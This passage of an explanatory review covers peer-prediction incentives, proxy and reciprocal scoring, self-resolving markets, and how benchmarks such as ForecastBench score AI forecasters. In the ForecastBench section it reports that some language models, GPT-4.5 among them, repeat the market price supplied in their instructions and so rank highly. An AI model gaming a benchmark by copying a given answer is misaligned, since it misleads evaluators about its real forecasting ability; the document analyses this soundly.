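Even when the serum works as intended, it rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If an advertisement had fooled every buyer into thinking a poor product was good, their honest answer would be "good".

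### Comparing answers across many questions

When two people agree on a single question, an evaluator can't tell whether both looked carefully or both always say "good", but their answers to many questions reveal the difference. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this difference to design a reward for tasks such as checking whether pictures are suitable for children.

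In the simplest version, two raters judge one picture in common, and each also judges a picture that the other has not seen. A rater earns a point if their answers on the common picture agree, and loses a point if their answers on the two separate pictures agree. Suppose half of all pictures are unsuitable and each rater, after a careful look, is right 80 percent of the time. They agree on the common picture when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On the separate pictures they agree half the time. The expected reward is

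0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18

Two raters who call everything suitable always agree on both the common picture and the separate ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who answer by tossing coins also score zero on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium gives raters a higher score than the one in which everybody makes an effort and reports honestly.

The proof assumes that each question has a correct yes-or-no answer and that the pictures all come from the same pool. It also assumes that a careful rater is right at least half the time, that a careless one learns nothing, and that raters do not know whose answers the evaluator will compare with theirs. The reward shrinks when one answer is rare. If only 10 percent of pictures are unsuitable, careful raters earn 0.06 instead of 0.18, and the evaluator has to scale up the payments to make the work worthwhile.

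Later designs dropped some of these conditions. Shnayder and colleagues (2016) extended the reward to questions with more than two answers. Other designs based rewards on mutual information, a measure of how much one person's answers reveal about another's. Lying or guessing can lower this measure but cannot raise it.

One such design is Yuqing Kong's, in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), which measures the information with a determinant. For yes-or-no questions, let a and d be the shares of questions on which both raters say yes or both say no, and b and c the shares on which they disagree in one direction or the other. The determinant ad − bc is zero when the two sets of answers are unrelated. For the careful raters above, it is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. Now suppose one rater distorts their answers, reporting yes with probability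 x after seeing a yes, and no with probability y after seeing a no. The determinant is then multiplied by

x + y − 1

This factor is 1 for an honest rater and 0 for one who always says yes. It is never above 1, so a rater cannot gain by distorting answers. A rater who reverses every answer has a factor of −1, but the design multiplies the determinants from two separate batches of questions, so the minus signs cancel and reversed answers earn as much as honest ones.

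Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward also can't detect when both raters reverse their answers, and Lehmann observes that even the designs built to resist collusion can't detect this. The number of questions required is a practical limit too. With ten possible answers, Kong's method needs about twenty questions per person, all similar enough for people to treat them the same way. Questions about pictures easily meet that condition, but questions about the long-run risks of different technologies may not.

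### Cheap agreement and occasional checks

All these designs assume that people who make no effort can only give a fixed answer or answer at random. Gao and colleagues argue that this is rarely true. A student who glances at an essay can see how long it is and whether it is full of grammatical mistakes. Someone can review a restaurant's decor without eating there.

Suppose students grade essays as pass or fail under Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward, and all of them pass the longer half. Two students always agree on an essay they share and agree half the time on separate ones, so each receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Careful graders who are right 80 percent of the time receive 0.18. Grading by length earns almost three times the reward because careful graders sometimes disagree about an essay's quality but everyone sees the same length.

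Gao and colleagues proved that no formula can rule this out if it uses only people's reports and does not rely on knowing in advance how their opinions are distributed. Some easily visible feature could have exactly the same statistical pattern as careful opinions. Reporting that feature would then earn the same reward without the effort of reading, so everyone would prefer to report it.

They studied spot checks as a remedy. With probability p, a teaching assistant also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on the assistant's grade. The assistant may make mistakes but must not be biased. For the remaining essays, the teacher can either use peer prediction or give every student the same fixed reward.

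With the fixed reward, the required rate of checking is easy to work out. Let c be the cost of reading carefully, and G the amount by which a careful student outscores a lazy one on a checked essay. Reading pays if pG is at least c, so

p = c/G

is the lowest rate that works. If reading costs a student the equivalent of 0.05 points and gains 0.25 points on a checked essay, the teacher must check 20 percent of essays. Honest effort is then each student's best choice, regardless of what the rest of the class does.

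Gao and colleagues proved that using peer prediction on the unchecked essays never reduces the number of checks, and may increase it, if the teacher wants honest effort to be the best equilibrium for every student. Suppose the class has settled on grading by length. Under peer prediction, a student who starts to read carefully will disagree with the others and lose points on unchecked essays, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well as for the effort. A fixed reward avoids this loss. The proof covers peer-prediction methods from twelve papers, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's. It does not cover Prelec's original method, which needs an unlimited crowd, or that of Miller and colleagues, which needs advance knowledge of people's beliefs.

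Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. Gao and colleagues differ partly because they assume that a teacher can hand out points freely, and doubling the points at stake halves the number of checks needed. An employer who pays in money can't raise rewards as freely. Gao and colleagues also report that their own spot-checking system was effective over three years of a large course.

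Spot checks require someone who can find the answers to at least some of the questions. Teaching assistants can grade a fifth of the essays, but nobody can yet check any forecasts for 2100. For such questions, the choice is between peer prediction, which has equilibria where people's answers carry no information, and just asking people what they think.

### Experiments with people

Xi Alice Gao had already compared those two options in an experiment with Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams (2014). Online workers played a simple version of peer prediction over many rounds. In each round they received one of two signals and reported one of two answers, and the instructions showed what each combination of reports would earn. The players soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more. A control group that received a fixed payment was more honest.

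Lehmann thinks the design favored the control group, because honesty took no effort and the players had many rounds to learn to coordinate. On a hard forecasting question, people paid a fixed amount might not bother to look anything up.

Experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum have had better results, but most of them did not really test it. Prelec had suggested that researchers need not explain the formula and could instead assure people that honest answers would score best. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. The method would work equally well without a formula, as long as people believed the assurance. The assurance may also be false, since honest answers score best only if the others are honest too and the assumptions hold.

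Two studies show how strong the effect can be. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would donate, and Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on giving money to a public good. In both, some people chose with real money, some answered hypothetically, and some answered hypothetically after the assurance.

| Measure | Real money | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with assurance |
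|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings donated (Weaver and Prelec) | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Share voting to donate (Barrage and Lee) | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The assurance removed nearly all the exaggeration in the first study and a little over a third of it in the second. Barrage and Lee got as much improvement by warning students that people tend to exaggerate. They also found that the assurance affected only women and people without experience of such studies.

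John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) gave psychologists the same assurance and asked whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. The assurance made them slightly more likely to confess. The survey also asked how many guilty colleagues would deny it, although the method's guarantee depends on everybody telling the truth.

There is a little evidence on the formula itself. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people said which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones. They received a running score but no assurance, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. But Frank and colleagues (2017) found that a running score added little to the assurance when people reported coin tosses and dice rolls for money.

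Lehmann considers an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) more informative, because participants got a full explanation of the rewards and no hint that honesty was the best policy. They had to say which of two boxes of colored marbles was the correct one, and they could do an unpaid chore to see a marble drawn from it. Some bet on the correct box, some bet on what other people would say, and some received a fixed payment. The first group did the most chores, followed by the second and then the third. Extra effort made people more accurate, so rewards based on other people's answers can improve judgments by getting people to look for evidence.

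Results conflict for questions with no agreed answer. Schoenegger (2023) gave people philosophical questions, and the assurance changed the answers to four out of seven. A follow-up with different questions found no effect. Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret, because nothing showed whether the changed answers were more honest.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that nobody should yet rely on them in science, policy or business, because the evidence is sparse and weak. He blames their complexity, since an incentive that people don't understand can't affect what they do. He also argues that the mechanisms should be compared with simply asking people, which usually works well enough.

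### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the predictions that the truth serum collects to choose an answer instead of to reward people. It selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share of the vote most exceeds its predicted share.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to get it wrong. Suppose 65 percent say yes and predict on average that 80 percent will agree, while the 35 percent who say no predict that 75 percent will say yes. The average prediction for "no" is about 22 percent. Its actual share of 35 percent is higher, so the method selects "no", although the majority said yes.

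Prelec and colleagues tested this method on several subjects and groups of people, and it chose the right answer more often than a majority vote or a confidence-weighted vote. Lehmann is less impressed, because specialists in combining forecasts do not normally use those two methods and because the average answers in these data were hardly better than chance. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) replicated the original result, but in their own study the method did not significantly outperform either kind of vote. Three studies by Rutchick and colleagues (2020) also found little advantage, and their participants did barely better than guessing.

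The method depends on the better-informed people knowing that they are in the minority, and on the others not knowing it. That is plausible for state capitals. But if 10 percent of people believed that the moon landings were faked, and people predicted on average that 5 percent would, "faked" would be the surprisingly popular answer. An evaluator with no answer key could not distinguish this case from the Philadelphia one using only the votes and predictions.

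Researchers have also used people's predictions of one another's answers to combine numerical forecasts. Palley and Soll (2019) asked people for their own forecast and for what they thought others would say, and used the second answer to avoid counting shared information twice. The correction helped in artificial tasks with biased coins, less so with grocery prices, and reduced the error by only about 1 percent for college basketball games.

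Peer-prediction scores can also help identify good forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen (2021) ranked participants in past forecasting tournaments using five peer-prediction methods and kept only the top 10 percent. Combining only these participants' forecasts slightly improved accuracy in many of the data sets, and all five methods did about equally well. Lehmann objects to treating such results as evidence that peer prediction makes people honest. Tournament forecasters already have a reason to be honest, because they expect to be scored against the outcome. If they had expected to be scored against other people's forecasts, they might have forecast differently.

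## 2017 to 2026: a better-informed judgment in place of the outcome

Peer prediction usually scores people against others who know no more than they do. Sometimes an evaluator can find a better-informed forecast, such as one from a panel of proven forecasters or the price in a busy betting market, and treat it as the answer. This is called proxy resolution, and Shiller had used a simple form of it when he ended his p* series with an average price. From 2017, researchers worked out what a proxy needs to keep forecasters honest and designed several ways to supply one. At least one major AI benchmark has scored its unresolved questions against market prices.

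### When honesty pays

Suppose a company asks a chemist how likely it is that a new kind of battery will ever be worth manufacturing. It will charge the chemist a penalty equal to the squared distance between this answer and the probability that an expert panel gives next month. The chemist doesn't know what the panel will say, but expects m on average, with a variance of v. The expected penalty for reporting r is

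(r − m)² + v

The chemist can't change v, so the best report is m. If the chemist believes 0.30 and expects the panel to say 0.40, an honest report has an expected penalty (0.30 − 0.40)² = 0.01 higher than a report of 0.40. That is half the 0.02 gap between the Brier scores of the best language model and elite human forecasters in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's October 2025 comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?*

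Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that, under squared error, honesty is the single best policy if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true probability. The panel can be far off on any one question as long as its errors average to zero. The outcome itself is also unbiased, but very noisy. For an event with a 30 percent chance, the outcome is always 0 or 1 and has a variance of 0.21, while a panel that is equally likely to estimate 0.2 or 0.4 has a variance of only 0.01.

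A forecaster's honesty depends on the bias they expect from the panel. A chemist who thinks an excellent panel is gullible will still slant the report. If the chemist wrongly trusts a biased panel, the report will be honest, but the company may then rank its advisers in the wrong order.

If the evaluator knows how often a proxy is wrong, a formula can remove the bias. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) gives one for proxies that say only yes or no. Suppose a panel's verdict is wrong 20 percent of the time, whatever the truth. The corrected penalty is

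(0.8 × penalty if the verdict is right − 0.2 × penalty if it is wrong) / 0.6

For a forecast of 0.7, this penalty is −0.043 when the panel says yes and 0.623 when it says no. If the true answer is yes, the panel says so 80 percent of the time, and the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the same as if the forecast had been scored against the true answer. The error rate is hard to learn without an answer key. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes how to build the verdict and estimate its error rates from the forecasters' own predictions, so the scoring still depends on the forecasters.

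### The crowd as a proxy

Witkowski and colleagues also built their proxy from the forecasts they wanted to score. The obvious choice is the average, but averages tend to be too timid. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two people each get an independent clue that is right 80 percent of the time. If both clues favor the claim, both people say 0.80, and so does their average. Together, though, the clues justify 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. Witkowski and colleagues therefore pushed the average, ȳ, away from 0.5:

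proxy = ȳ² / (ȳ² + (1 − ȳ)²)

This turns 0.80 into 0.94. If both people had read the same clue in the same newspaper, 0.80 would already be correct. How far to push the probability depends on how much information people share. The exponent of 2 came from earlier seasons of the same forecasting tournament, in which outcomes were known.

The tournament was the Good Judgment Project, which supplied forecasts of world events to the American intelligence agencies. The experiment used 98 questions from 2013 and 2014 and 210 pairs of forecasters who had both answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, the researchers drew 30 of the shared questions at random and scored them against the outcomes to see which forecaster did better. They then tried to predict that result from up to 30 other questions, scored either against outcomes or against the proxy.

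With 30 questions, scoring against outcomes picked the same winner as a second set of 30 outcomes 71 percent of the time, and scoring against the proxy did so 65 percent of the time. But the winner on 30 questions isn't always the better forecaster. If 30 outcomes identify the better forecaster with probability c, two sets agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so 71 percent agreement implies that c is about 0.82. By the same reasoning, the proxy identified the better forecaster 73 percent of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes, probably because a single outcome is mostly luck.

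The proxy's advantage vanished as questions were added, and its success rate seemed to level off below that of the outcomes. Averaging over more questions removes noise but not bias. The experiment tested only whether a proxy can rank forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues left for later work the question of whether people stay honest when they know the proxy determines their score.

Lehmann's review cites some evidence on that point. In work by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on low-probability events, people forecast more accurately under proxy scoring than when they were simply asked, and about as accurately as under the Brier score. Court and colleagues (2018) rewarded people for coming close to the median forecast of what Australian films would earn. The participants' forecasts beat random guesses, but the same people did much better on other questions that were scored against the truth.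 Lehmann can't tell whether the scoring or the difficulty of the questions made the difference.

### Teams that predict each other

Policy questions need a proxy because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Comparing forecasts of deaths with and without a mask mandate can mislead, because governments are more likely to order masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who believes masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

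Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose true answer never arrives. The organizer recruits people with good forecasting records on questions that did resolve, and asks them what would happen if a policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. The recruits work in two teams that cannot communicate, and the organizer pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The organizer hopes that the best way to guess what a group of careful forecasters will conclude is to work out the answer carefully.

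It may not be the easiest way. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They can all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. All three are equilibria. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and everyone who does the work reaches 500 million, only the last equilibrium remains. The second assumption seems demanding here, since careful modelers could easily reach very different totals.

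People may also withhold information that only they have. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds a relevant article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it too, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasters in large teams can safely use such information. But this also requires whoever finds the article on the other team to persuade most teammates, because one person's forecast hardly moves a median.

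In their first experiment, in June 2021, the researchers asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided the participants into three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. Another 17 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments, answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the average of the group that competed for nothing, so lower is better.

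| Group | What decided the prizes | Error of the central forecast | Error over the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 people | A random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| 423 people | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 428 people | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecast, people who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as those who tried to match the outcome, and clearly better than those whose prizes depended on luck. Across the full range of forecasts, which included ones such as "a 5 percent chance of being lower than this", the superforecaster-matching group did somewhat worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03).

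Lehmann points out that the recruits were predicting the forecasts of an outside panel, rather than two groups predicting each other. The recruits may have thought the panel much more accurate than themselves, and the panel was competing to predict real outcomes. The result supports proxy scoring when people trust the proxy and something ties it to real outcomes. Two teams forecasting the year 2100 would have only each other's forecasts to predict.

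### A pandemic as a test case

The second study did have two teams compete. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited about two dozen forecasters with excellent records to predict American deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of them. The teams had two weeks, and their members worked alone for the first four days.

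The teams, which had never seen each other's work, ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Their combined forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last for that year.

Nobody can score those estimates, but the forecasts without a new policy could be checked against reported deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,212, and the country had reported almost three times that many before the end of September. These errors show that agreement between the teams guarantees little about accuracy. Both teams had read the same epidemiological models and news, so they could share a mistake without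 communicating. Their ranking of policies could still be right, since people can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know which measures slow it.

Later research gave the ranking mixed support. A study of European regions also found that limits on large gatherings did little, and other analyses likewise found weak evidence for contact tracing. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version of the policy was stricter than many of the orders and recommendations that American authorities issued.

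After the tournament, the researchers anonymously asked participants whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who responded, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15 percent. If some experienced forecasters misreport their beliefs by that much for modest prizes, an evaluator should expect at least some misreporting when the rewards are larger.

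### A market that settles itself

The two-clue example exposes a weakness in scoring anyone against a separate, equally informed person. Someone whose clue favors the claim believes 0.80. They think there is a 68 percent chance that the other person's clue agrees, in which case that person will say 0.80, and a 32 percent chance that the other person will say 0.20. The expected answer is

0.68 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.61

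The best report is therefore 0.61, and honesty costs an extra 0.036. Now suppose that the other person sees the first report before answering and adds their own clue to it. They will say 0.94 if the clues agree and 0.50 if they don't, so the expected answer is

0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80

By the martingale property, if a rational judge knows everything the forecaster knows and more, the expected value of the judge's forecast is the forecaster's belief. A better-informed later judgment is therefore an unbiased proxy for the outcome, as long as the forecaster reported that belief truthfully.

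Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, built a market on this idea. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each report a new one. After every report the market stops with a small probability α. The last trader's forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. The final k traders receive a flat fee, because too little information arrives after them, and nobody knows in advance whether they will be among those k. Every other trader, who moved the market's forecast from q₀ to q, receives

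r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

This measures improvement in cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score averaged over yes and no, weighted by the last trader's probabilities. If r were 0 or 1, it would equal the payment in an ordinary prediction market with logarithmic scoring.

The design needs k because a trader might try to mislead the person whose forecast will decide the payment. Suppose the market stands at 0.50 and a trader's weak clue justifies 0.60. The trader could report 0.90, pretending to have a strong clue. If the next trader believes this, has only another weak clue to add, and is the last to report, the final forecast will average about 0.90. The lie then earns an expected 0.36, while an honest report earns 0.02. But if enough traders follow to bring the final forecast close to the truth, the lie loses an expected 0.29, while the honest report still earns 0.02.

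Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if enough traders follow. The proof assumes the following:

- Traders are fully rational and indifferent to risk, and all of them know this about one another.
- They started from the same beliefs, and know that too.
- Different clues always lead to different beliefs, so later traders can work out from a forecast what its maker had seen.
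- Once the true answer is given, one trader's clue says nothing about another's.
- Every clue carries at least a minimum of information, and none is overwhelmingly strong.

In the paper's formula, the number of traders needed depends heavily on the quality of their clues. To guarantee that a trader can shift the expected final forecast by no more than one percentage point from their own belief, 21 later traders are enough if each has a clue that is right 80 percent of the time. If the clues are right only 60 percent of the time, the formula gives 149. People have mostly weak clues about the distant future, so questions about it would need the largest markets.

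The market has one clear advantage over simpler kinds of peer prediction. If all the traders repeat the same number without thinking, they earn nothing, because nobody improves on the forecast before them. They could still coordinate in other ways, for instance by all swapping the meanings of yes and no. The proof also assumes that traders already have their information, so it does not cover people who must first spend a week reading. Srinivasan and colleagues describe experiments as the most important next step.

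Evidence that a self-resolving market works would have to come from traders who knew how the market would settle. Suppose that organizers open a market for betting on which published findings will replicate, run out of money for the replications, and settle every bet at the closing price. Even if the prices proved accurate, they would not be such evidence, because the traders had expected to be paid according to real replications and so had the ordinary reasons to forecast them.

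### An expert consensus that was wrong

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is a harder test for all these designs because it turned out to be 9/4, not the 2 that many experts expected. A mathematician in 2020 might have given ω = 2 a probability of 0.60 while expecting a panel of colleagues to say 0.95. Under proxy scoring, honestly reporting 0.60 instead of 0.95 would have added 0.35², or 0.12, to the mathematician's expected penalty. Reciprocal scoring would have created the same pressure, since a second team of specialists would have shared the first team's consensus.

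In a self-resolving market, the mathematician could have moved the price to 0.60. Under the theorem's assumptions, later traders would have inferred that somebody had good grounds for doubt and adjusted their own estimates. Real traders would have seen only the new price, and might well have pushed it back up. Anticipating this, the mathematician would have expected to lose money by trading honestly, unless the market was likely to stay open until the proof appeared.

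The designs therefore work best when people's gaps in knowledge are independent of each other, and worst when a whole field shares an assumption. An evaluator often can't tell which case applies, because in both the panel is confident and its members agree.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

A proxy for the outcome is especially important in forecasts of catastrophe, because it lets the organizer pay advisers within weeks instead of waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. In March 2022, *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommended reciprocal scoring for such forecasts. It also suggested using the method to judge which questions are worth asking and which measures would reduce a risk most.

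From June to October of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on one of the risks. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They also included questions about the next few years so they could check the participants before the long-term questions resolve.

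By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the result doesn't show which group to trust about the year 2100. If one group had done much better, that would have been some reason to prefer its long-term forecasts, but a limited one, since estimating a figure for 2024 and estimating the chance of extinction may require different skills.

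The result also matters for reciprocal scoring, which relies on recruits with a record of good forecasting and on their skill carrying over to questions nobody can check. The tournament tested the first requirement over three years but cannot test the second until some of the long-term questions resolve.

### AI systems scored on market prices

Researchers who test AI forecasters face the same delay. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that regularly tests language models on questions about events that have not yet happened. Half of its standard questions, such as how many protests will take place in Niger next month, come from public data. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and some have distant deadlines. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that the market questions in one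 edition have deadlines as late as December 31, 2050.

Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores a model by the squared distance between its forecast and the crowd's forecast from the previous day. It then replaces this provisional score with one based on the actual outcome. Karger and colleagues justify the provisional score by noting that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the deadline approaches. That is a good reason to trust the score in the last week before an election, but a weaker one when the question is about 2050.

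One way to avoid the problem is to use only questions due to resolve the next day. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark that does this, taking 30 heavily traded questions a day from the betting site Polymarket. It needs no proxy and gives results quickly, but it can't measure how well a model forecasts more distant events.

Market prices also affect ForecastBench scores after questions resolve. Since 2025, the benchmark has adjusted Brier scores for difficulty, because models released months apart answer different questions. Its main leaderboard measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's squared error, so a model that scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.15 gets credit for the difference. Both scores still depend on the outcome, and the price is used only to adjust for difficulty. *Beyond Brier* points out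 that when all models answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score changes every total by the same amount and does not change the ranking.

The instructions to models on the main leaderboard include a recent market price, and some models repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Staying this close to the given prices was enough to make it the best language model on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones. Under the provisional rule, repeating the price would earn a nearly perfect score on any question whose price had not moved.

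In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get on resolved questions by copying the price given with each one. ForecastBench now reports results as a Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always answering 0.5. In August 2026, a forecaster who had copied every price exactly would have scored 70.9. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it.

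### When the model knows more than the market

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best human forecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute had listed the same caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

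The relevant comparison for proxy scoring is with the market. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price in the instructions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest to doing significantly better were Cassi's system, whose average squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters, whose error was 0.017 lower. Each result would be significant if tested alone, and Dominus thinks it fair to judge them that way because other people had singled them out beforehand.

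If a system really does know more than the market, scoring it against the price becomes perverse. Let a be the system's forecast, c the crowd's and o the outcome, and suppose that the system has already taken the crowd's forecast into account as well as anyone could. Then, on average,

(c − o)² − (a − o)² = (a − c)²

The left side is the system's true advantage over the crowd, and the right side is its penalty under the provisional rule. The two are equal, so the more a system improves on the crowd, the worse its provisional score. For example, if a model correctly gives a probability of 0.30 when the market price is 0.40, its expected Brier score is 0.21 and the market's is 0.22. But until the question resolves, the model has a penalty of 0.01, while a forecast that copies the market price has none.

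If Cassi's advantage of 0.022 is real, and its forecasts make the best use of the price, the provisional rule would have penalized it by about 0.022 for being right. That penalty is larger than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. The rule can still detect gross errors, such as a forecast of 0.9 for something that the market puts at 0.02 for good reason. This makes it useful for sorting weak models, but it becomes less useful as models approach the market's accuracy.

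Waiting helps even if the question stays open. Suppose the market price in the example falls from 0.40 to 0.32 over the next year as news comes in. Measured against the new price, the model's forecast of 0.30 has a penalty of 0.0004 and the old market forecast of 0.40 has a penalty of 0.0064, so the ranking is now correct. The later price is a better-informed judgment, as in a self-resolving market. But the price for a question about 2050 may barely move in a year, in which case the evaluator learns almost nothing.

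If market prices later move toward a model's earlier forecasts on question after question, the forecasts must have contained information that the prices did not yet reflect, because nobody should be able to predict the next change in a rational price. An evaluator could run this test on unresolved questions without treating any price as the truth. The test would stop working if traders began to consult the same model, since prices would then move toward its forecasts whether or not the forecasts were right.

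## 2023 to 2025: logical consistency checks on AI systems

An evaluator can find some errors in a model's forecasts without waiting for later market prices, because forecasts made on the same day can contradict one another. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.5 to the event not happening, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, whatever happens later.

### A pair of bets that must lose

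The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti explained the fault in terms of bets. Suppose the model trades at its own probabilities, paying 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, so the model is certain to lose 10 cents. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the model for 90 cents and make the same profit. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

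De Finetti also proved the converse. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states that for any finite list of events, no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. A model whose answers allow no Dutch book therefore can't fail any other coherence test on those same answers, though it may still fail once the evaluator asks about more events.

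The argument treats a probability as a price at which the model would bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls this the behavioral interpretation of belief. The interpretation fits a language model awkwardly, since the model has no money to lose. However, incoherence also reduces accuracy. Changing the forecasts from 0.6 for the event and 0.5 for its negation to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.410 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The gain is certain but tiny, and one of the two forecasts always gets worse.

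### Claims that no observation settles

It is unreasonable to expect fully coherent probabilities for mathematical claims. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require everyone to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible for anyone who hasn't computed the digit.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a weaker standard. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as the prices of shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and let computer programs trade them. The reasoner meets the standard if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They found an algorithm that meets it. Its probabilities become coherent in the limit and often reflect patterns in which statements are true long before those statements are proved. For example,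 if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to each claim that a particular digit is a 7. But the algorithm is far too inefficient to run on a real problem, so an evaluator can't use it to work out what probability a model should give to P ≠ NP.

Other claims can be neither verified nor falsified by any observation. One example is the claim that after some year, malaria will never kill anybody. A century without deaths wouldn't verify it, and another death wouldn't refute it, because the deaths might stop later. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) turns a bet on such a claim into a game. The claim's holder names a year, say 2080. The opponent then names a later one, say 2150, and the holder wins if malaria kills nobody in 2150. The price of the claim is what traders will pay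 to play the holder's side.

The alternative of checking the claim on the years observed so far can keep giving the wrong answer however many years pass. For example, the claim that there is a largest number is true of the numbers up to any limit, but false of all numbers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that under the game, in an idealized market of computer programs, the price tends to 1 if some program could win for the holder against every opposing program. If neither side has a winning program, they showed only that the price converges to some value.

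Their market doesn't cover a claim like "Bob committed the crime", whose truth no future observation will reveal. They note that such a claim is still correlated with things people can observe, such as whether office supplies go missing after somebody hires Bob, but they leave how to bet on it as an open problem. A judgment about the merit of an argument is probably a claim of this kind too.

### Chess engines, forecasts and bail

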